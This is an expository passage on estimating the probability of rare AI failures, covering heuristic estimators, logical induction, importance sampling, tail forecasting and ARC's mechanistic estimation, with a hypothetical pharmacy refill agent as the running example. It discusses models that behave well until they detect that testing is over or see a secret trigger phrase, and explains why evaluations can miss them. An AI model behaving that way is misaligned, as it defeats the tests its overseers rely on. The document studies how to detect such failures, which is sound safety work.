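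The next case took mathematicians much longer to see through. Fermat's last theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³. A heuristic argument points the other way. Take b no larger than a, so that a³ + b³ lies between a³ and 2a³. Of the a³ whole numbers in that range, a have the form a³ + b³ and about 0.26a are cubes. If these properties are independent, the expected number of matches is

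a × 0.26a / a³ = 0.26/a.

The sum of this over all values of a grows without limit, so the estimated probability that a solution exists is 1. The sum grows slowly, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

The presumption of independence fails here because solutions would come in families. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one through this formula. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

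Such reversals seem to be unusual. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, thinly spread. Mathematicians found solutions in 1988, the smallest with d = 422,481, so the heuristic argument was right that they exist. Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking that figure too seriously because they had no formal standard for what counts as convincing.

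They distinguish two reasons an estimate can be wrong. One is chance, as when an interval happens to contain fewer primes than average. The other is defeasibility, the possibility that a new argument will change the estimate completely. The probabilities in these examples measure only chance, so an estimator can assign a probability of 1 to something false. They say that the estimates need not be calibrated. If the refill agent's developers multiply several small probabilities and get one in a billion, the figure means little until someone has searched hard for connections between the failures. The good record of such estimates in number theory is probably weak evidence about AI systems, because an attacker can look for inputs on which several safeguards fail together.

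### Choosing which arguments to show

True arguments can also mislead if someone selects them to favor a conclusion. Nine of the 20 digits in the earlier sum are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. If someone who wants a high estimate proves the values of only those nine digits, the estimate becomes 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. Every proof is correct, but the estimate is further from the actual sum of 78 than the original guess of 90 was.

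An opponent could reply by proving the low digits, but taking turns doesn't always fix the problem. Suppose each term in a long sum has a one in three chance of being 2 and is otherwise −1, so the average term is zero. If one side reveals a 2 and the other reveals a −1 in each exchange, the estimate rises by one every time. The 2022 paper describes an infinite sum of this kind whose true value is finite, but the debate drives the estimate up without limit.

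The developer who writes a safety case also chooses what goes into it. A reviewer can correct for this only if they know how the developer searched and what else the developer found. A heuristic estimator does not receive that information.

### Deductive and inductive estimates

Failure-free testing is inductive, since it assumes that unseen cases resemble those already seen. The estimators that Christiano, Neyman and Xu most want are deductive, working from the definition of a quantity to its value. Suppose the first ten digits in the sum had all been 7. A deductive estimator would count those ten digits as 7 and leave the other ten at 4.5, for a total of 115. An inductive reasoner would suspect that something was making the digits 7 and guess a total closer to 140.

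The inductive guess is good only if the first ten digits are representative of the rest. The deductive one doesn't need that assumption, which is attractive when tests may differ from real use. Deduction can also estimate probabilities that no feasible amount of sampling could. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. If each output bit behaves like an independent coin flip, each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

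A deductive estimate fails if it overlooks some structure, a weakness that sampling doesn't have. Christiano and colleagues accept that seeing a circuit output 1 on 1,000 random inputs is much more convincing than a heuristic argument that it nearly always does. They value the heuristic argument because it may show why the circuit behaves as it does. They eventually want to estimate rare failures of neural networks, where a deductive estimator would be worth using only if it did at least as well as sampling.

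### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Linearity and respect for proofs still allow unreasonable estimators. In 2024 Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proposed an additional principle, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected them. In the simplest form, where Π is the set of arguments the estimator has received,

G(Y − G(Y | Π) | Π) = 0.

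A reasoner whose beliefs follow the laws of probability has a similar property. Suppose someone proves that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, 6, 7 or 8. The estimate for the whole sum rises to 6.5 + 19 × 4.5 = 92. Finding the exact digit will change it to 90.5, 91.5, 92.5 or 93.5, which average 92. The reasoner knows the estimate will move but can't say which way. By the same logic, if a developer expects each further review of the refill agent to raise its estimated failure rate, the present estimate is too low.

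The researchers call the general version iterated estimation. If Π′ is some subset of the arguments in Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, the estimator's guess about what it will estimate after seeing more arguments should equal its present estimate.

A second property, error orthogonality, says that the error should also be unrelated to any other estimate the estimator could already make. For any expression X, and any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

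G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

Suppose an estimator of the refill agent's risk is right on average, but its estimates are too low for patients who take many medicines and too high for those who take few. Adding a multiple of the number of medicines would then improve the estimates. Error orthogonality requires the estimator to have made this correction already.

Both properties have a weakness because they concern G's estimates of its own output. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule that recognises expressions of the form G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) and returns the required answer, without making the estimator better at anything else. The properties also help little in finding G, since even the simplest test of them involves G's own code, which nobody has written.

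### Accuracy over many problems

To avoid this circularity, Christiano and colleagues tried replacing the outer G with an average over a distribution D of similar problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E_D[(Y − G(Y | Π)) X] = 0.

An estimator is accurate with respect to X = 1 if its errors average zero. It is accurate with respect to itself if multiplying every estimate by a constant can't reduce the mean squared error. For yes-or-no events, a calibrated estimator passes both tests, but passing both doesn't guarantee calibration. Each additional predictor makes the requirement stricter. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ passes both tests but is not accurate with respect to c₁, because adding 2c₁ would make it perfect.

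Linear regression, the standard statistical method for combining predictors, always produces an accurate estimator. The difficulty is computing the weights. The researchers studied the expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero, meaning variables that together follow a bell-shaped distribution. To calculate it, one divides the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results for every possible pairing. Four variables have three pairings:

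E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = C₁₂C₃₄ + C₁₃C₂₄ + C₁₄C₂₃.

Twenty variables can be divided into pairs in about 655 million ways, and 40 variables in about 3 × 10²³. Some very large groups of these pairings are regular enough for a computer to add up quickly, and each partial sum is a reasonable estimate of the full sum.

Suppose an estimator receives two such partial sums, each covering 100 pairings, with k pairings in common. When the covariances are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, regression gives each sum a weight of 100/(100 + k). The estimator therefore adds the sums if they share no pairings, and takes half of each if they are identical, to avoid counting everything twice. Setting the weights requires k, and the researchers proved that computing the overlap is #P-hard for large structured groups of pairings. A fast method for computing it could also be used to count the solutions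 to a large class of logic puzzles, which computer scientists believe no fast method can do.

The proof covers only estimators that take a weighted sum. The researchers conjectured that no other efficient way of combining the two would be accurate either. They also found a way to estimate the overlap by sampling, but it can become exponentially slow when the partial sums are nearly the same. In 2024 they left open whether an efficient approximate method exists for every case.

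Their other case study shows that accuracy can favour the wrong estimator. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the sum of all products that take one number from each row and each column. For the grid with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For large grids nobody knows an efficient way to compute it, but there are quick estimates based on averages:

| Estimate | Calculation for this grid | Result |
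|---|---|---|
| From row averages | 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 | 10.5 |
| From column averages | 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 |
| From the overall average | 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 | 12.5 |

A natural way to combine them is to multiply the first two and divide by the third, which gives 10.08 here. This estimate is never negative for a grid with no negative numbers, and a presumption of independence justifies it. But the researchers know of no natural distribution of grids over which it is accurate. The regression estimate is accurate over grids of random numbers, yet it sometimes gives a negative permanent for a grid with no negative numbers. The researchers found no natural way to correct this while keeping the estimate accurate.

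They therefore rejected accuracy as the definition of unpredictable errors. Perhaps their strongest reason is that somebody has to choose the distribution D, and the choice seems arbitrary. A safety reviewer has the same problem when choosing which other systems to compare the refill agent with.

### Logical induction

An earlier theory does achieve a kind of calibration about mathematical facts. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and updates these probabilities as proofs arrive. In one of the paper's examples, a reasoner asked whether the tenth decimal digit of √10 is 7 might say 10% after a minute, 1% after a day of calculation, and 0% in the limit.

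*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a stock market to set a standard for an algorithm's probabilities. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. An efficient strategy runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that the computation it needs doesn't grow too fast as the days go by.

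Suppose the algorithm kept pricing statements of some recognisable kind at 10 cents, and three in ten turned out to be true. A trader who bought a share in each would gain an average of 20 cents a share. As long as proofs kept arriving to settle the bets, the profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore eventually correct any lasting error that an efficient trader could exploit.

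A logical inductor reasons inductively about mathematics. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a learner that gives more weight to methods that have predicted well. It would not change its probability for a conjecture merely because someone presented a good heuristic argument. It could learn to trust such arguments after seeing many of them succeed, but logical induction doesn't explain what makes one valid.

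A guarantee in the limit gives almost no protection for a safety decision that someone must make this year. If an engineer replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders can't make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. It could also miss a single disaster, because a trader who foresaw a catastrophe priced at one cent would make a large profit only once, and the definition rules out only profits that grow without limit. A conformal guarantee is weaker in other ways, but it holds for a stated number of calibration cases. The logical induction algorithm is also impractical, and MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes it as computable but inefficient.

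The theory suggests a finite test. A regulator could take an estimator's past forecasts whose outcomes are now known and check whether simple betting rules would have made money from them. A rule such as "bet on harm whenever the patient takes more than five medicines" could reveal an error that an overall calibration score would miss. Like any calibration check, the test needs many forecasts with known outcomes.

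### What nobody has defined

Nobody has yet defined the number that a calibrated reasoner would expect given a set of arguments, so a safety case that appeals to this expectation does not yet refer to a definite number. Requiring linearity and respect for proofs is not enough to define it. Neyman found an algorithm that satisfies both when estimating how often a logical circuit outputs 1, but arguments that contain no useful information can change its estimates. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues hoped that the principle of unpredictable errors would exclude such algorithms. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where most of this work was done, reported in 2024 that it had not found a satisfactory way to formalise the principle. By then ARC had mostly turned to a related approach, which models the activity inside a neural network statistically.

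The theory also has no rule for how much probability to reserve for arguments that nobody has thought of. An estimator that reserves none will sometimes be certain of something false, as with the neighbouring primes. Always reserving some prevents this, because the estimator is then never certain without a proof. Without a rule for the amount, two careful reviewers of the refill agent could accept the same arguments and still disagree about its failure rate by a factor of ten. They could compare the accuracy of their earlier estimates, but there is no existing formal standard for judging which of them reasoned correctly.

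## Can failures too rare to sample be estimated?

Nobody has defined the best estimate that a set of arguments supports, but researchers can still test estimators on quantities whose true values they know. Much of this work is on low probability estimation, which means estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in a feasible number of samples. Suppose the refill agent places a harmful order whenever a message contains a certain string of characters, and one ordinary request in a billion contains it. At 100,000 requests a year, the developers would expect one harmful order every 10,000 years. If a pharmacy chain's software update then adds that string to one message in 100, the agent places 1,000 harmful orders in a year.

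Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, state the problem formally. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no property C of outputs, the task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x comes from D.

A million random samples will almost certainly contain no failures whether the probability of failure is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The difference can matter because a deployed system may handle far more inputs than its developers tested, and because attackers or ordinary changes in use can make rare inputs common. The hardest case is a model that behaves well until it detects a sign that testing is over, such as the year being 2032 in an example from *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025). Testers could look for such a model by choosing an input distribution that gives every possible real input some probability, however small, and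 estimating the chance of a catastrophe under that distribution.

### Searching for failures and extrapolating to them

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate a rare event with few samples. Suppose one request in a million comes from a patient with a rare kidney disease, and the agent harms one in ten of those patients and nobody else. The failure rate is then one in ten million. Testers who know about the disease can draw half of 2,000 test requests from such patients, and will see about 100 harmful orders. These patients are 500,000 times more common in the test than in real use, so each harmful order counts for 1/500,000, and the estimate is

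100 × 0.000002 / 2,000 = 10⁻⁷.

Testers who draw inputs from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p weight each failure by p(x)/q(x). The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every input on which the system fails, but it can still be badly wrong if q hardly ever produces some of them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a 2026 preprint, warns that such gaps can make the estimate collapse even when the testers see plenty of failures.

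Wu and Hilton compared two importance sampling methods with two methods that don't search for inputs that cause a failure. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They counted it as a "failure", though a harmless one, when a model ranked one particular token (a word or piece of a word) above the 48,261 others. By running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, they found 256 tokens for each combination of model and input type whose true probabilities of ranking first were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method then estimated those probabilities from only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the tokens to rank first even once under random sampling.

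The simpler importance sampling method samples a token more often if it tends to raise the target's score. It treats each position in the input separately, so it can miss a failure that needs two tokens together. The other method takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find such combinations.

The alternative is activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. The main version records the model's last internal activation on random inputs. It splits each activation into a part a, along a direction that makes the target token more likely, and a remainder b. The split makes the two parts uncorrelated, and the method assumes they are also independent. It can then pair every a with every b, turning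 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and count how many would produce the target. A cruder version assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a bell curve.

Both importance sampling methods beat both kinds of extrapolation. The simpler search did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. The bell curve did hardly better than giving the same estimate for every token. Wu and Hilton measured the error with

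p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is now the true probability and q the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the measure punishes false reassurance more than false alarm.

An estimate of zero has an infinite error on this measure, and importance sampling often returned zero because it had found no input that produced the target. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have those probabilities. They repeated the comparison with a measure that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while the main extrapolation method overestimated probabilities, most of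 all for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. A chance of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine chances of one in ten. The method draws activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target, varies them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If s measures closeness and L₁, L₂ and so on are the thresholds, the estimate is

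P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂) × …

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the main extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate. A safety reviewer might prefer that bias, but it is a property of these small models and could reverse on another model.

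Importance sampling has a more basic limit, since it must find an input that causes the failure. If a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its input equals one particular value, no feasible search would find such an input, but the probability is easy to estimate deductively. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in extrapolation, even though it performed worse in their comparison. They also acknowledge that their test was artificial, because anyone worried about a single token could filter it out, whereas real catastrophes probably involve long outputs or many actions.

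### Rare answers from larger models

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

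Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with fewer samples by building an unsafe copy of each model. They made the copy less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They then sampled answers from the copy and weighted each by how likely the original model was to give it. The results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

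An estimate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk from other wordings. Phi-4, another of the models, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Another AI model reworded the request in 25 ways, none designed as an attack, and the wording most likely to get a harmful answer had a 19% chance of doing so. The lowest estimates are also the least certain, because the researchers checked their method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a figure of one in a million.

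### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A developer who has measured the risk of many requests can try to forecast how bad the worst one will be after deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this from the ten highest risks in a test set. For each request they estimate p, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

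ψ = −log(−log p).

They then assume that far enough into the tail, the fraction S of requests with a score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores and extends the line. Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third between these two groups, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the worst of 10,000 requests should have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

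Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But across all the settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

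Most of these tests defined risk as the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test that sampled whole answers also produced accurate forecasts. The method also predicted well how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions, although such answers may not reflect what the model would do as an agent.

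The straight line has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns, and the line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. But ten points can't show that the pattern continues. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test set, and always drew both from the same distribution. They suggest the method could extend to billions of requests, far beyond the range they checked.

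The forecast is most believable when danger increases gradually, so that the riskiest test requests are milder versions of the ones that will cause trouble. If a model acts harmfully only when it sees a secret phrase, every request without the phrase could have a negligible risk, and the ten highest scores would contain no information about the phrase. Angell and colleagues improved the inputs to this method by replacing the specific sentences with their own estimates of harm. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst risks among the rest, but those requests also came from the same source.

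### Estimating from a network's structure

A mechanistic estimator works from a network's weights and structure and never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each has a probability of one in a million and the network's structure shows that they are independent, then

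P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

About three million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities, while observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸. The smaller number is enough only if the three conditions are independent. If the same inputs met all three, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than under independence, but sampling each condition separately would give the same results.

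ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but mechanistic estimators are deductive, like the one that revised its estimate of a sum only for the digits already proved. If a mechanistic estimator ran a network on 100 inputs and got 1 every time, it would not conclude that the average output is 1 without an explanation of why.

Such an estimator can be terrible without good explanations, so ARC has set a standard for it. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as random sampling with about the same amount of computation, provided that it receives a suitable explanation of the network. In symbols, let M be the type of network and θ its weights. Let x be the random input, and let c be a second input, the context, which varies the question. For every M there should be an estimator G, and for every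 θ an explanation π no longer than about the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling 1/ε² inputs, and G may take about as long as running the network on that many inputs. If there were only one question, the explanation could contain the answer. The context prevents this trivial solution because the explanation is too short to hold the answers for every possible context.

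ARC believes the principle because it thinks a result too unlikely to be chance must have a cause in the network's structure. Take a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, an estimator given this fact as an explanation can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

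Even if the principle is true, it does not by itself solve the problem of rare failures. For a failure with a small probability P, the variance is about P, so the principle allows a typical error of ε√P. That error is smaller than P only if 1/ε² is greater than 1/P, which requires as much computation as finding the failure by sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured networks, as in the example with three conditions.

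### Cumulant propagation, layer by layer

The most successful mechanistic estimator so far, cumulant propagation, works on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Cumulant propagation summarizes the activity in each layer with numbers called cumulants, and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activity departs from a multivariate bell curve, for which they are all zero.

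A tiny network shows the steps:

1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The first layer computes z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.
3. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which changes each mean to 0.399 and each variance to 0.341.
4. The second layer subtracts one result from the other, giving a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682.
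5. If this difference followed a bell curve, its average after another ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329.

The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. The error comes from step 5, because the difference between two ReLU outputs does not follow a bell curve. Tracking third-order and higher cumulants can correct for this. The approximation is also better in a wide network, where each neuron sums many small contributions, and the total is usually closer to a bell curve.

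Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, turned this into an algorithm with a proven advantage over sampling. Running a network with n neurons in each layer takes about n² steps, so sampling reaches a squared error of ε² in about n²/ε² steps. For small enough errors, their algorithm needs about n/ε² steps, which makes it faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and large n, and it covers only polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU.

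They then tested it on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method became worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Width helps the method, but depth hurts it because each layer's approximation feeds into the next.

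To test the algorithm on rare events, Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output neuron's value would exceed a high threshold in a network with four hidden layers. They gave it about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that much computation, ordinary sampling can barely detect a probability of one in 5,695. For probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. It beat the other methods they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

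All these guarantees concern networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, and they describe the average error over many such networks. A language model takes text as input, and training gives it weights that are far from typical of random networks. ARC has not come close to covering such a model. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, matching the accuracy of sampling on one with 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough.

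### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on these algorithms, with a prize pool of $100,000. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd scored each program by multiplying its squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, with lower scores being better. Any share below half counted as half. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

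Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons each. In the published results, sampling methods did best. The best entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of directions that covers the space more evenly, and saved computation by skipping neurons that rarely become active. One of these entries scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling (skye_nygaard, 2026, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*). jamesrahenry (2026) collected the contestants' reports in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* when the phase closed in August.

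| Phase 1 method | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread inputs (skye_nygaard) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Evenly spread inputs with a mechanistic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mechanistic estimator (Team Puffi) | 16.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The mechanistic entry in the last row improved on cumulant propagation. Its error was 77% lower than the third-order version's, and it beat the fourth-order version with about 1/200 of the compute. Its squared error was still 7.94 times that of sampling with evenly spread inputs on the same networks. The same team had more success combining mechanistic estimation with sampling. They calculated the first nine layers mechanistically, compared the result with their samples at that point, and used the difference to correct the final answer, which reduced the error by about 18%.

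Choosing better inputs may bring little further improvement. Another contestant proved that, in an approximation that treats the networks as infinitely wide, no fixed, positively weighted set of equally many inputs could do more than about 0.02% better than the set the leading teams used. Further progress would then have to come from more efficient computation or from methods that adapt to the particular network, as mechanistic ones do.

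The contest's second phase suits mechanistic methods better because its networks are wider relative to their depth, with 1,024 neurons in each of 16 layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, n is the number of neurons per layer, and K is the highest order of cumulant used. L/n falls from 1/8 in the first phase to 1/64 in the second, so with third-order cumulants this limit becomes 512 times smaller. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that took a weighted average of three parts covariance propagation and one part sampling, and improved on its baseline by about 25%. The final ranking depends on networks that no contestant has seen.

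### Who finds the explanation?

David Matolcsi, who contributed theoretical work to Wu and Hilton's study, published a critique of ARC's research agenda in 2025. One of his main objections is that nobody knows how to find the explanations that a mechanistic estimator requires. The matching sampling principle is only the claim that a suitable explanation exists. For a trained language model, that explanation might have to account for everything in the weights that affects the output, including whatever the model has learned about medicine, grammar and people.

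ARC proposes building the explanation while the network trains. Under this "train and explain" version of the principle, every training algorithm has a second algorithm that tracks it and records each new piece of structure as it appears. The second algorithm may take about as long as the training itself, so it might double the compute needed. ARC considers the extra compute well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

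Watching the training may be necessary as well as convenient. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, nobody could feasibly learn the model's structure by studying the finished model, but a record of how training produced the weights might still reveal it.

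*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by an ARC researcher, calls this part of the plan half-baked. ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind, and the researcher says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a huge red flag. ARC has come closest with a network that has two layers of weights and trains only the second. In 2025, it reported that it could probably learn the necessary explanation during training, but had not finished the estimator that would use it.

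### Triggers of astronomically low probability

Matolcsi also objects that the probabilities involved may be astronomically small. Suppose a model acts harmfully only when its input contains a particular sequence of 20 tokens. If testers draw each token at random from 50,000, the chance that the sequence appears at a given position is 50,000⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁴. An estimator with an error of even 10⁻³⁰ could not distinguish this model from a safe one.

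Harmless accidents could also hide the trigger. If the harmful output were a command of ten tokens, a crude estimator that treated the model's output as random would give it a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. That is far more than the trigger adds, so the estimates for a safe model and a treacherous one would be nearly the same. Wu and Hilton anticipated this problem and say that the definition of a catastrophe must be so demanding that a model could not meet it by accident. If it required 100 particular tokens, for instance, the chance of an accident would fall to about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, far below the probability of the trigger.

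A very small probability is not hard to estimate when the structure behind it is known. If an explanation showed that the model compares the 20 tokens with a stored list, the estimator could multiply 20 simple probabilities, just as it multiplied three in ARC's example. Without that explanation, the estimator would have no basis for including a trigger in its calculation. The objection about rare triggers therefore depends largely on the objection about finding explanations, which ARC has not yet answered for any realistic network.

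### ARC's plans

The 2026 account describes the system ARC hopes to build. Software would monitor a model's training and turn the structure it finds into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would combine this advice with a description of the inputs, which ARC is willing to learn from samples, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would train the model further to reduce that probability, perhaps without ever having seen a catastrophic output.

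ARC's more modest near-term aim is to build estimators for more kinds of network, including transformers, which language models use, and recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step. It has spent little time on realistic inputs, though it now regards handling them as a series of well-defined technical questions. It has also largely set aside a related project to detect when a model produces a good-looking output for the wrong reasons, because nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

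The researcher says the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to train the model towards. Someone must define a catastrophe mathematically before an estimator can calculate its probability. For the refill agent, the developer again faces the problem of defining "injures the patient". A developer could start with narrower harms, such as an order above a maximum dose, and use importance sampling to look for rare inputs that cause them. No mechanistic estimator can yet do the same for an agent built on a modern language model.

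## When does a calibrated estimator become misleading?

Until mechanistic estimators work on language models, developers have to trust estimators mainly on the basis of their past accuracy. Even an estimator with an excellent record can be badly wrong about the next system. Real users may send requests unlike those in the past cases, the developers may have picked the system because its estimate was favourable, or the system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

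### A different mix of requests

Suppose testers draw an input x with probability p(x), real users send it with probability q(x), and the system fails on it with probability f(x). If no input is more than k times as common in use as in tests, then

failure rate in use = Σ q(x) f(x) ≤ k Σ p(x) f(x) = k × tested failure rate.

The developers don't have to know which inputs cause failures. If they are sure that k is at most ten for the refill agent, they can support its limit of one in 10,000 by showing a tested rate below one in 100,000. That takes about 300,000 failure-free tests instead of 30,000.

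But k depends on the input whose frequency increases by the largest factor. Suppose the agent always misreads a certain dose abbreviation, with harmful results, and the abbreviation appears in one test request in a million. Then a hospital whose staff often use the abbreviation joins the service, and it now appears in one request in 100. This makes k at least 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000, and the agent's failure rate goes from 100 times below the limit in testing to 100 times above it in use. A run of 30,000 tests would miss the abbreviation 97% of the time. Allowing for such a k in advance would take 300 million failure-free tests. If the abbreviation never occurs in the test distribution, no value of k is large enough.

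Before release, the best remedy is to make the tests broader than the expected use. If the developers put the abbreviation into one test in 1,000, k for that input falls to ten, and 30,000 tests will include it about 30 times. This works only for inputs that somebody thought of or collected. The bound also assumes that f(x) stays the same. If a manufacturer doubles the strength of a tablet, an order that was safe last month can be an overdose today, even though patients are sending the same requests.

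### Recalibrating after errors

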